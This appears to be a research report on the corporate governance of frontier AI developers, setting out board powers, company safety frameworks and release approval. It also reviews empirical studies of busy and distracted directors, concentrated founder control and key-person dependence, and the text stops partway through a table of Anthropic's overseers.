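# Divided attention, concentrated power and key-person dependence in the governance of frontier AI developers

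## Why might a leader's other commitments matter for AI safety?

Corporate governance is the set of laws, bodies and customs through which a company's owners and directors control it and hold its managers to account. At frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, this system also governs safety decisions. These are decisions about whether to train, use internally, release, restrict or delay a model, given the harm it might do. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of the people who lead or oversee these companies also hold other jobs, own other businesses, or hold enough votes that nobody can overrule them.

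There is so far little direct evidence from AI developers on whether these arrangements make safety decisions worse. Economists and legal scholars have studied similar arrangements in ordinary listed companies for decades, but they have mostly looked at the effects on profit and share value.

### What a board does

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive runs it day to day. Delaware law governs many large American companies, and the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts every corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director, with or without a reason. The main exception is a board whose directors serve staggered terms.

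The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, list a board's tasks. Directors choose, monitor and, when necessary, replace the chief executive. They also review strategy, oversee large investments and acquisitions, and decide how much risk the company will accept. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that a few of the largest transactions also need shareholders' consent. The OECD's list does not require the board to decide on product releases. Directors may make those decisions themselves, but they usually leave them to the chief executive.

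Most directors work part-time and depend on what managers tell them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Part-time oversight would hardly be possible without that rule, but it also means that a director doesn't breach a duty merely by never checking the information behind a summary. Boards can also act with members absent. By default, a majority of directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three votes can decide a matter for a board of nine.

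An independent director is a board member with no job at the company and no material business tie to it. Such directors are most useful where managers and shareholders want different things, such as on executive pay, succession or a takeover. Boards often assign these subjects to small committees of independent directors, and some have a separate risk committee. A Delaware board can delegate nearly all its powers to a committee, but not the power to change the bylaws. The OECD considers the full board still responsible for whatever the committee does.

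*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), a recent Delaware case, shows how these parts work in practice. By the judge's account, MPower, a lender to international students, urgently needed cash in January 2025. Two funds that already held much of its debt offered the money on terms that would raise their combined stake from about a quarter of the shares to nearly 85%. Two directors whom one of the funds had placed on the board recused themselves from the vote because of that fund's interest in the deal. The board then appointed a special committee of three disinterested directors, which hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Recusal did not end the funds' influence, however. According to the shareholders' complaint, one of the two recused directors still argued against letting shareholders vote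 on the deal, and no such vote took place.

MPower was also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that some AI developers have adopted. In an ordinary company, as Cook sets out, directors must seek long-term value for the shareholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. An ordinary board can therefore delay a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the shareholders, but a public benefit corporation's board can delay it even if the shareholders would lose on balance.

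The statute allows directors to strike this balance much more than it forces them to. It gives the public no right to sue over the balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue (for a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less). Directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Cook dismissed the MPower shareholders' claim under this protection. The first two conditions are still demanding for a director with too little time or a stake in the outcome.

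### From a test result to a release

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models and for responding when a model reaches a danger threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks. Nine define thresholds by what a model can do, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment.

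If a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice useful help with part of the work of making a dangerous pathogen, staff compare the result with the developer's risk threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers that sell in the EU, asks for measurable thresholds and a safety margin, since tests can understate a model's abilities. At this stage, the safety team and the executives above it must normally still judge whether an ambiguous result counts. If the model exceeds the threshold, engineers add safeguards, such as filtering its answers or limiting access to vetted users, and test again. A report then goes to senior executives, often the chief executive, who decide whether to release the model, restrict it or wait.

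The board can intervene at several points. Long before the test, it can approve the framework, including the threshold. While the decision is pending, a committee that receives the test report can ask for more work or, if the board has given it the power, overrule the executives. After release, the directors can order the company to withdraw the model or dismiss the chief executive. By then the harm may have happened, and if the developer has let the public download the model, nobody can recall it.

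The EU code divides responsibility similarly. Executives who run research and products manage the risk, while another executive who does neither monitors how they manage it. Internal or outside auditors check the process, and a board committee or other independent body oversees all of it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Both texts leave the decision to the company and don't require the board to make it.

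On paper, at least, executives hold most of the decision-making power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten earned at least half marks for defining how the company decides to go ahead or stop. Only three provided for board-level risk oversight, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion. The scores apply only to the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse in practice.

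The documents have also become less binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Firm rules partly settle in advance whether to pause, so as they loosen, more depends on the attention and incentives of whoever decides at the time. Outsiders can see even less when a developer uses a model only internally, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites researchers who suspect that internal checks on such decisions may be largely absent.

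### Time, interest, power and dependence

Suppose the safety team asks for six more weeks of testing after the pathogen result. There are four different reasons the team might not get that time, and discussions of overstretched or over-powerful leaders tend to conflate them.

One reason is a shortage of time, which can cause problems even when the leader's motives are good. A committee member who sits on four other boards might read only the two-page summary of a model's test results and miss that the tests were run before the model was upgraded. Researchers use the term "busy director" for someone with many board seats, which in most studies means three or more. The OECD accepts that too many seats can interfere with a director's work.

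When a leader's interests conflict, the problem is their motives. Suppose an AI developer's chief executive also owns a drug-discovery firm that has built its next product on the developer's new model, and argues against delaying the model's release by six weeks. Having more time for the job would not remove the conflict, and might only help the executive argue more persuasively. Company law has rules for related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and someone who helps run it, or a business that person owns. Delaware law protects such a deal from challenge if informed and disinterested directors or shareholders approve it, or if it is fair. But a release date can favour an executive's other company without any deal between the two companies.

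If a founder who holds most of the votes orders a release, directors who object know that the founder can replace them. The law gives the board authority over the chief executive and gives shareholders authority over the board, so a chief executive who holds most of the shareholder votes controls the board meant to check their power.

The last mechanism is key-person dependence, the degree to which a company's value or functioning would fall if one individual left. Directors who have the votes to insist on six weeks give way because they believe the chief executive would resign and take the best researchers along. Hamdani and Kastiel, in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, argue that even truly independent directors struggle to confront a superstar CEO, one whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable. Such influence does not require many shares. Wang (2025), in *Superstar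 CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law*, notes that Elon Musk owned about 12.8% of Tesla and Jensen Huang about 3.5% of Nvidia. Wang also cites the turmoil at OpenAI after the board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

Hamdani and Kastiel think such power has limits. It fades when investors lose faith, and the two scholars expect boards to act once the likely harm to the company exceeds what the chief executive adds. These limits may do less for safety, because the scholars also expect shareholders to tolerate misconduct that hurts outsiders as long as the company's value holds up.

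Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. Limiting board seats frees up a leader's time but doesn't require them to give up their investments, and recusal achieves little if the recused leader can fire the people who make the decision. A leader may also have all four problems at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which one led to a decision.

Outside roles and concentrated authority may also benefit safety. Outside roles bring knowledge and contacts. For example, a director who also serves at a pharmaceutical company may spot a weak biosecurity test sooner than a colleague without outside roles. The OECD suggests that fixed limits on board seats may be less important than shareholders' confidence in the directors, and recommends disclosure of their other posts. Concentrated authority lets a leader act quickly or accept commercial losses, for example by delaying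 a release. A founder whom nobody can outvote can hold a model back for six months while rivals release theirs and investors complain, whereas a chief executive who feared being fired might not. But the same founder can cancel the delay just as easily. Concentrated authority makes the outcome depend more heavily on one person's judgment, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone whether that is better or worse on average.

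### How researchers measure the effects

Most of the studies rely on a few measures of company performance. Return on assets is a year's profit divided by total assets, so a company that earns $100 million on assets of $2 billion has a return of 5%. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the cost or book value of its assets. If investors value the same company at $3 billion, its Q is 1.5, which suggests that they expect its assets to produce more value than they cost.

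Neither profit nor Tobin's Q measures safety. Six extra weeks of testing lower this year's profit, but the accounts don't show the accident that the testing prevented. A company that gets away with a reckless release, meanwhile, looks well run. Tobin's Q is also less reliable for AI developers because much of what they own, such as research findings and staff know-how, barely appears in their accounts. Their Q may therefore be high for reasons unrelated to governance.

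Forced CEO turnover, the rate at which boards dismiss chief executives, is a more direct measure of oversight. Researchers usually examine how strongly that rate responds to poor results. For example, if attentive boards dismissed 8 in 100 chief executives after a bad year and 2 in 100 after a good one, while busy boards dismissed 4 and 2, the busy boards would be responding less to poor results. Companies seldom admit to a dismissal, so researchers infer it from press reports, the executive's age and what he or she did next.

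Whatever the measure, simply comparing companies with and without busy directors can mislead, because companies and directors choose each other. A successful, well-known company attracts people whom other boards also want, so busy directors are associated with high profits they did not cause. A company in difficulty may recruit a well-connected director for help, which makes busy directors look harmful. Statisticians call this problem selection. Adjusting for size, age and industry accounts for some of the differences between companies, but not for those that nobody recorded.

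Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, events outside the parties' control that change one factor and so allow them to isolate a cause. A director's illness, or a crisis at another company where the director also serves, is an attention shock: it draws the director's time away from a company that did nothing to bring it about. The usual way to analyse such an event is difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the affected companies with the change elsewhere over the same period. With invented figures for return on assets:

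| | Before the shock | After the shock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with a distracted director | 8.0% | 6.0% | −2.0 points |
| Comparison companies | 7.0% | 6.5% | −0.5 points |

The estimated effect of distraction is the change at the affected companies minus the change at the comparison companies, or −2.0 − (−0.5) = −1.5 percentage points. The comparison companies also lost half a point, presumably because the year was bad for everyone, so attributing the affected companies' whole 2-point fall to distraction would overstate the effect. Comparing the two groups only after the shock would understate it, since that gap is just half a point and the affected companies started from a higher level.

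This method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shock. Researchers can check whether the groups did so in earlier years, but cannot prove that they would have continued to. The assumption fails if, for example, the crisis that distracted the director also hurt the company directly, as a scandal at a major customer would. The method also estimates only the effect of a sudden lapse in a director's attention, which may differ from the effect of a director who has always been busy and whose colleagues have learned to work around it.

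## Do directors with many commitments oversee less well?

Older studies count the boards a director sits on, and they disagree about whether directors with many seats do any harm. Newer studies follow a company after something elsewhere suddenly takes up a director's time, and they generally find that the company does modestly worse.

### Counting board seats

A board seat is a sizeable part-time job. *Going Overboard?* (Cashman, Gillan and Jun, 2012) cites an estimate by the National Association of Corporate Directors that one seat took 228 hours in 2011. At that rate, four seats would take about 900 hours a year, nearly half a full-time job, and many directors already have a full-time job. But extra seats may also be a sign of a good director. In 1983 the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that companies seek out directors who have monitored well elsewhere. If so, a company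 with busy directors has better directors than most.

Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, found no sign of harm from directors holding several board seats. At 3,190 American companies with assets of at least $100 million, they compared the number of seats per director in 1995 with the company's market-to-book ratio, a close relative of Tobin's Q, two years later. After adjusting for size, earlier profit and other differences, they found slightly higher values at companies whose directors held more seats, but the difference was small enough to be chance. To look for neglect more directly, they examined 133 companies facing shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud. Directors at these companies held 1.77 seats on average, against 1.75 at companies in the same industries without such a lawsuit. In a random sample of 300 companies, directors with three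 or more seats sat on more committees than their colleagues did. Boards evidently trusted busy directors with committee work, but the researchers had no data on how much effort anyone put into it.

Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, reached the opposite conclusion using data on 508 of the largest American industrial companies from 1989 to 1995. They called a board busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more seats, which was true of about a fifth of the boards. Companies with busy boards had a market-to-book ratio about 0.04 lower and a return on assets 0.24 percentage points lower, though Fich and Shivdasani did not consider the latter gap particularly large. Their result on dismissals is more worrying. Boards with a majority of outside directors were normally more likely than insider-dominated boards to dismiss a chief executive after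 poor results. But where most of those outsiders were busy, poor results made no detectable difference to the chance of dismissal.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams defined busyness. Ferris and colleagues relied mainly on the average number of seats, which can hide how the seats are spread. Fich and Shivdasani illustrate the problem with four boards from 1993:

| Company | Seats held by each outside director | Average | Share with three or more | Busy board? |
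|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host Marriott | 8, 4, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Gannett | 9, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3.4 | 40% | No |
| Clorox | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 2.7 | 50% | Yes |
| MGM Grand | 8, 2, 1 | 3.7 | 33% | No |

MGM Grand has the highest average number of seats only because one of its three outside directors held eight. Clorox has the lowest, yet half of its outside directors held three or more. When Fich and Shivdasani used averages in their own data, they too found no significant link between seats and company value. Perhaps colleagues can cover for one overstretched director but not for half a board. The result may also be fragile, since it holds for the share of busy directors but not for the average number of seats.

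The choice of companies also affects the result. In 11,494 company-years of data from 1999 to 2008, Cashman and colleagues found that busy directors were associated with worse performance among the large companies of the S&P 500, but with better performance when they added smaller companies. When they used firm fixed effects, which compare each company in years when its board was busier with the same company in other years, the relationship was negative whichever companies they included. It was also weaker after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American rules on company accounts and audit committees.

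One would expect this change of sign if able people are offered more seats, and the data of Ferris and colleagues suggest that they are. Directors whose companies had been more profitable held more seats and were more likely to gain another the following year. A comparison between companies therefore mixes the effect of ability with the opposite effect of busyness. Suppose that an able director adds 1 percentage point to a company's return on assets, but holding four other seats reduces that gain by 0.8 points. The company still does 0.2 points better than one with an ordinary director who isn't busy. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that busyness is harmless, even though the able director would have added the full point without the other seats.

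In this example, the 0.2 points matter to a company choosing between the able, busy candidate and the ordinary one, while the 0.8 points matter more to a board whose existing member is about to accept another seat. Much of the disagreement over busy directors seems to come from treating these two decisions as the same question.

Fixed effects remove only the differences between companies that stay constant over time, so they don't correct for companies that recruit busy directors just as results decline. Fich and Shivdasani examined 2,314 appointments of outside directors, along with later departures, and found no sign that poor results made boards busier. That is reassuring, although a board may foresee trouble and recruit busy directors before the trouble appears in the accounts.

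Busy directors may also suit some companies better than others. *How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) describes a study by Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan (2013) in which busy directors had a positive effect at companies recently listed on the stock market. Field and colleagues attributed this to the directors' advice, since they did not expect busy directors to monitor closely. The managers of a newly listed company may never have dealt with public investors or made a large acquisition, so a director who has seen both at several other companies can help them a lot in a few hours.

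OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies too, and may gain more than most from well-connected advisers. But checking whether a model is as safe as its developers believe is a form of monitoring rather than advice, and it requires directors to spend time on the details of one company's tests.

### When something else takes up a director's time

Fich and Shivdasani open their paper with a case that shows why outside events are appealing as evidence but hard to interpret. In December 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Elaine Chao, who sat on six corporate boards, would join the incoming American cabinet and so have to give up her seats. The shares of all six companies rose, by a market-adjusted average of 3.8% over two days. Investors may have been glad to see a busy director go, but, as Fich and Shivdasani acknowledge, they may equally have been pleased that six companies would soon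 have a former director in the cabinet.

Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted directors*, used the deaths of directors and chief executives as a cleaner natural experiment. When a committee member dies, the surviving members have more committee work and less time for the other companies on whose boards they sit. They compared those companies with others whose directors had served on the same board as the person who died but took on no extra committee work. Share prices fell only at the companies whose directors had taken on extra work. The fall was larger if the director was already busy, had an important role on the board or was more independent.

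Hauser (2018) studied mergers that abolish a board. Directors of the acquired company can lose their seats, which leaves them more time for the other boards they sit on. Masulis and Zhang report that Hauser, like Falato and colleagues, concluded that busyness destroys shareholder value. Renjie and Verwijmeren, in *Director Attention and Firm Value*, point out that a director who loses a seat may also lose useful business contacts. This does little to weaken Hauser's conclusion, because losing contacts should have hurt the remaining companies and made any benefit harder to detect. Hauser's design is also unusual in using changes in the number of seats a director holds, which is what limits on board seats would change.

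### Shocks to unrelated industries

Deaths and mergers are rare. Renjie and Verwijmeren count 220 sudden deaths in the study by Falato and colleagues. Renjie and Verwijmeren looked instead for turmoil in whole industries, which happens far more often. For example, one of two similar software companies might have a director who also sits on the board of a carmaker. If a crisis hits the car industry, that director will probably spend more time on the carmaker, and the software company will get less attention than the other one.

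To turn this into a number, they give each outside director a distraction score:

*director's score = sum, over the director's other boards, of (weight × shock)*

The shock is 1 if the other company is in a different industry and that industry is in turmoil, and 0 otherwise. An industry counts as in turmoil if its share prices are more volatile than usual and the increase is among the ten largest across 49 industries. The weight is the other company's market value divided by that of the company under study, capped at 1. This weighting reflects earlier evidence that directors give more time to their larger and more prestigious companies. The company's score is the sum of its directors' scores divided by the number of outside directors.

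A software company worth $10 billion, for example, might have six outside directors, one of whom also sits on the board of a carmaker worth $5 billion and another on that of a carmaker worth $20 billion. During a crisis in the car industry, these two directors score 0.5 and 1, the other four score 0, and the company scores 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25. That is slightly above 0.21, the average among companies with any distraction.

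Across 2,264 companies between 1996 and 2017, Tobin's Q was 2.3% to 3.3% lower at the average level of distraction than with no distraction. Incompetent directors are an unlikely explanation, because the distraction comes from turmoil across a whole industry, which one director could hardly cause. Renjie and Verwijmeren also found that company value fell after positive shocks as well as negative ones, though by more after negative ones. If trouble in the car industry, for example, were simply spreading to software companies with links to it, good news for carmakers should have helped those software companies.

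### Illness, awards and crises at other companies

Masulis and Zhang covered the widest range of distractions. They followed S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2013 and recorded events that would occupy an independent director elsewhere. Some were personal, such as a serious illness or a major award. Others happened at another company where the director had a board seat, such as a takeover, a chief executive's departure, a misconduct investigation or a decline in results. They excluded events at major customers and suppliers of the company being studied, because these might have affected it directly. They counted a director as preoccupied if such events covered at least half of the company's financial year, or a quarter for illness.

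By this measure, 21.9% of independent directors were preoccupied in a typical year, so the average director was preoccupied about once every four and a half years. On a board of nine, having one preoccupied independent director lowered return on assets by about half a percentage point, or 2.9% of the median company's return of 15.7%. It also lowered the logarithm of Tobin's Q by 3.76% of its median, or about 0.02, which means that Q itself fell by only about 2%. The paper's introduction gives the same 2.9% and 3.76% for a rise of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in the share of independent directors who are preoccupied.

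Including so many kinds of distraction also weakens the design, because the most common was a falling share price at the director's other company, and a poor director might cause trouble at both companies. Masulis and Zhang therefore repeated the analysis with illnesses and awards alone. The effects on profit and value were similar in size, but the estimates were less certain because there were few cases. The results also held when they dropped every event connected with poor performance.

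One of their checks raises doubts about Falato and colleagues' study of deaths. They looked at a similar situation, in which directors' committee colleagues at another company had fallen ill or left without a replacement, and found weak effects. A colleague's death may create more work than an illness or a resignation, so the two tests are not identical. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the extra-workload result alone.

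### Directors who run other companies

Stein and Zhao (2019), in *Independent executive directors*, studied people who sit on one company's board while working as an executive at another. How a chief executive's outside roles affect their own company is a separate question. They matched directors to their employers in a sample of 27,585 company-years from 1996 to 2016. They treated a director as distracted in any year when the employer's share return was in the bottom fifth, assuming that executives put their employer first when it is in trouble.

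One distracted director lowered return on assets by 0.35 percentage points, from an average of 13%. For a company with $2 billion of assets, that is $7 million of operating profit a year. A matched difference-in-differences comparison gave a similar estimate, 0.32 points. With firm fixed effects, however, the estimate shrank to 0.13 points, or $2.6 million for the same company. Much of the original figure may therefore have come from lasting differences between companies that tend to have distracted directors and companies that don't. The estimated fall in Tobin's Q, about 0.04, hardly changed.

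Here too, a weak executive might explain both the employer's bad year and the other company's poor results. Stein and Zhao tested this by randomly moving each director's bad years to other years in the same job, 1,000 times. If lack of ability were the cause, the effects should have remained, since an incompetent director is incompetent every year, but they disappeared.

They also examined whether distracted boards still dismiss chief executives for poor results, using 571 forced departures, about 2.4 for every 100 company-years. They estimated that a fall in company performance from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the probability of dismissal by 95% when the board was attentive and by 73% when one director was distracted.

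These percentages can reflect a small difference in actual dismissals. If a chief executive's chance of dismissal is 2% before performance falls, it rises to 3.9% (2% × 1.95) with an attentive board and about 3.5% (2% × 1.73) with a distracted director. Among 1,000 companies whose performance fell this far, attentive boards would dismiss 39 chief executives and boards with a distracted director would dismiss about 35.

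This small gap is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and loses significance once Stein and Zhao add firm fixed effects. Their matched comparison gives a much wider gap, with increases of 86% and 29%. This variation suggests that 571 dismissals are too few to measure the effect precisely.

Stein and Zhao found that distracted boards' dismissals of chief executives are less closely tied to the company's results. These boards do not dismiss fewer chief executives overall. They accounted for about 19% of company-years but 24% of forced departures. Stein and Zhao suggest that bad years for a whole market or industry both distract directors and lead to more dismissals.

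### What goes wrong on a distracted board

Weaker scrutiny could let managers do too much or too little, and the studies disagree about which happens. Stein and Zhao found that investors reacted worse to acquisitions announced while a director was distracted, and five-day share returns were about 0.27 percentage points lower. The effect came mainly from distracted directors who had acquisition experience, and Masulis and Zhang found the same pattern. This is consistent with managers pushing through poor deals that an attentive expert would have questioned.

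Renjie and Verwijmeren found instead that companies with distracted directors invested less and announced fewer acquisitions, and that the deals they did announce were no worse than usual. If managers had merely been waiting for approval, the companies would have caught up once the directors' attention returned, but they did not. Renjie and Verwijmeren conclude that managers work less hard when they are less supervised. But the drop in capital spending was only about 0.6%, which seems too small to explain a fall of 2% or 3% in company value. Either the managers also did less work in ways that investment figures don't capture, or something else contributed to the fall in value.

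The distinction matters more for safety than for profit. Managers who take it easy might put off building better tests, but they might also be slow to release a risky model. Managers who push through badly examined projects would release it too early. Given the competition between frontier AI developers, releasing too early seems the more serious danger, but none of these studies measured anything close to it.

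Shareholders can be distracted too. Kempf, Manconi and Spalt (2017), whose method Renjie and Verwijmeren adapted, found that when turmoil in one industry distracted funds and other institutional investors, managers of other companies in their portfolios tended to make more investments that destroyed value. Stein and Zhao cite similar work by Liu and colleagues, who also found that companies suffer when their large investors are distracted. Renjie and Verwijmeren offer a reason why managers might respond differently when directors are distracted than when investors are. Attentive investors would notice a wasteful takeover even if the directors did not, but few people notice when managers do little for a year.

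The evidence most comparable to safety decisions concerns pay and accounts, where directors must check what managers want or claim. Stein and Zhao found that chief executives earned 2% more when one director was distracted, and 3.4% more when one member of the pay committee was. A distracted director also raised the chance that the company would later have to correct its accounts because of irregularities such as suspected fraud, from 1.7% to 2.1%. Masulis and Zhang measured the quality of accounts using unusually high audit fees, and found that it suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee.

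An audit committee reviewing a company's accounts and a safety committee reviewing a model's test results both rely on information prepared by managers, who may have reasons to present it favourably and know far more than the committee does. But a distracted audit committee has a good deal of support, because outside auditors check a listed company's accounts under detailed rules and courts punish fraud. A safety committee may have less support, so its members' attention may matter more. This argument rests on an analogy, and nobody has tested it.

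### How large and how certain the effects are

Most estimates of the lost value are close together. Stein and Zhao estimate a loss of 2.2% of the average Tobin's Q and describe the estimates of Hauser and of Masulis and Zhang as about 2%. Falato and colleagues' estimate is higher, at 4.6% to 7.3% of share value in the year after a death. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these studies draw on the same 1,500 or so large American companies in overlapping years, and so cover largely the same directors.

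The estimated losses in market value are also hard to reconcile with the estimated losses in profit. Stein and Zhao calculate that one distracted director costs the average company in their sample $420 million in market value. That company has assets of $10.6 billion, so a fall of 35 basis points in return on assets amounts to about $37 million a year. Investors would have to expect that loss to continue for roughly eleven years to justify the fall in value, and longer under the estimate with firm fixed effects. Yet Masulis and Zhang's results suggest that the impact falls mainly in the year of the distraction. Perhaps investors read a lapse in oversight as a sign of deeper problems. Until someone explains the gap, the smaller profit estimates seem the safer guide to the effect of distraction.

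Researchers also have only a rough idea of how much attention directors lose. They usually measure it by attendance at board meetings, but American companies must disclose only whether a director attended fewer than 75% of them. The data therefore don't show when a director goes from attending every meeting to attending four in five. Taking part by telephone also counts as attendance. In Stein and Zhao's estimates, the chance of falling below the threshold was 2.04% for a distracted director and 1.56% for others. Masulis and Zhang found a larger difference, of 1.2 percentage points, but nearly all distracted directors still attended at least 75% of meetings.

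Outsiders judging a board can learn little from a good attendance record about whether a director read the papers or asked for the results behind a summary. If distraction makes companies perform worse even though nearly all distracted directors still attend, most of the harm must come from what they fail to do before and during meetings.

Masulis and Zhang also found that, among directors who bought or sold their own company's shares, distracted ones made 0.82 fewer trades a year, compared with a median of two. They take this to mean that the distracted directors knew less about the company, but busy people might also have less time to trade.

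It is also unclear how far these results apply to directors who are always busy. If busyness wears directors down, an extra demand should do the most damage when the director already has many commitments. Falato and colleagues found this, but Masulis and Zhang found larger effects when the distracted director held fewer than three seats, and Stein and Zhao's results were mixed. Masulis and Zhang's finding could mean that boards learn to manage without their busiest members, or that those members were contributing little in the first place.

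Studies also disagree on whether other directors can make up for a distracted colleague. In Stein and Zhao's data, one distracted director lowered return on assets by 84 basis points on boards with fewer than nine members, but by only 17 on larger ones. Renjie and Verwijmeren also found that companies with more outside directors suffered less when any one of them was distracted. Masulis and Zhang, however, found stronger evidence of harm on boards of at least eleven than on boards of seven or fewer. They suggest that large boards work less efficiently and so depend more on effective independent directors. Somewhat more evidence supports the simpler explanation, that small boards suffer more because they have fewer people to share the work.

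### Why distraction matters only if directors are useful

If a company does worse when a director stops paying attention, the director must have been doing something useful before. Masulis and Zhang regard this as their main result. Earlier research had struggled to show that independent directors benefited shareholders, and some critics thought they were there only for appearance. The effects of distraction suggest that many of them do useful work, at least when they have time.

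The pattern of effects supports this reading. Masulis and Zhang found no significant harm when the distracted person was an outside director with ties to the company, who was unlikely to be a reliable check on its managers anyway. They also looked separately at co-opted directors, who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. A typical increase in distraction among the other independent directors lowered return on assets by 0.7 percentage points. For co-opted directors, the fall was 0.3 points, which could have been chance. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive may be weaker monitors even when they are paying full attention.

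The same logic explains a limit of these findings that matters for AI developers. Masulis and Zhang's main analysis of company results excludes companies where one director holds most of the votes, and companies with dual-class shares, which give some holders more votes than their share of ownership. Independent directors have much less influence at these companies. In a separate analysis of 1,120 company-years at such firms, the effects pointed in the same direction but were statistically weaker, perhaps because the sample was small. But directors' attention could plausibly matter less at a company where a founder can overrule them, and giving those directors more time would then achieve little.

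Directors' attention seems to matter more where a company is hard to understand from outside. Masulis and Zhang measured this difficulty using, among other things, the size of analysts' forecasting errors and the number of businesses a company runs. Distraction did more damage to the value and accounts of companies that were harder to understand, although the evidence for profit was weak. Frontier AI developers would probably also rank as hard to understand on any comparable measure for safety, since outsiders see little of their internal testing.

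The studies also suggest that it matters a great deal which director is distracted. On a safety committee of four, perhaps only one member has the technical background to notice that a model was tested without the tools its users will have. If that member spends the month before a release dealing with a crisis at another company, the other three may attend every meeting and not know to ask about the missing tools.

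## How much time can the overseers of AI developers give to safety?

Executives usually make release decisions, so a developer's overseers need enough time and information to notice a bad decision before it takes effect. How much time and information they have depends on the company's rules and on their other work.

### Who approves a release

Under Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues comment on the draft, and outside specialists usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term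 Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no Anthropic stock and elect a majority of the board.

In most cases, the board and the trustees learn of the decision but do not approve it. They both have to approve the report only if an argument about "marginal risk" plays a major role. Suppose tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon, but the executives want to go ahead because a rival's model already gives the same help. This marginal risk argument is convenient for a company in a race, so requiring a second opinion makes sense. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, and presumably also decides whether the argument played a major role.

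Anthropic's directors could still order the company to hold a model back, since Delaware law puts the business under their direction. The trustees have no general power over releases. They can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic gave them both powers in April (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees must also receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter.

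Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review it and demand reports. OpenAI announced in 2024 that executives would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. On paper, that is a more explicit power to stop a release than Anthropic's policy gives its board.

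The other three developers' 2025 frameworks kept more of the process inside the company. At Google DeepMind, an internal body such as its AGI Safety Council had to accept the safety case for a model that had reached a danger threshold. At Meta, a leadership team approved a release after specialists had reviewed the remaining risk. xAI made "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. These details may have changed since, because developers often rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026.

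How long oversight takes also depends on the rules, because an overseer needs longer to judge a developer's argument than to check whether a model has crossed a line. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its executives now explain why they believe the benefits justify the risks.

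### What else the overseers do

In October 2026, Anthropic had eight overseers who did not work for the company: four of its directors and four trustees. At least five had demanding jobs elsewhere, and three of those five ran an organisation. Palazzolo (2026) listed the directors' main jobs in May, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the trustees' jobs in October. The OpenAI entries below date from late 2025 and cover the board's chair and the members of its safety committee.

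| Overseer | Position | Other main work | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic director | Chief executive of Anthropic | October 2026 |
| Daniela Amodei | Chair of Anthropic's board | President of Anthropic | October 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic director | Co-founder of Netflix, and its chairman when he joined Anthropic's board in 2025 | May 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director | Former Microsoft finance chief and White House deputy chief of staff | May 2026 |
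| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic director | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | May 2026 |
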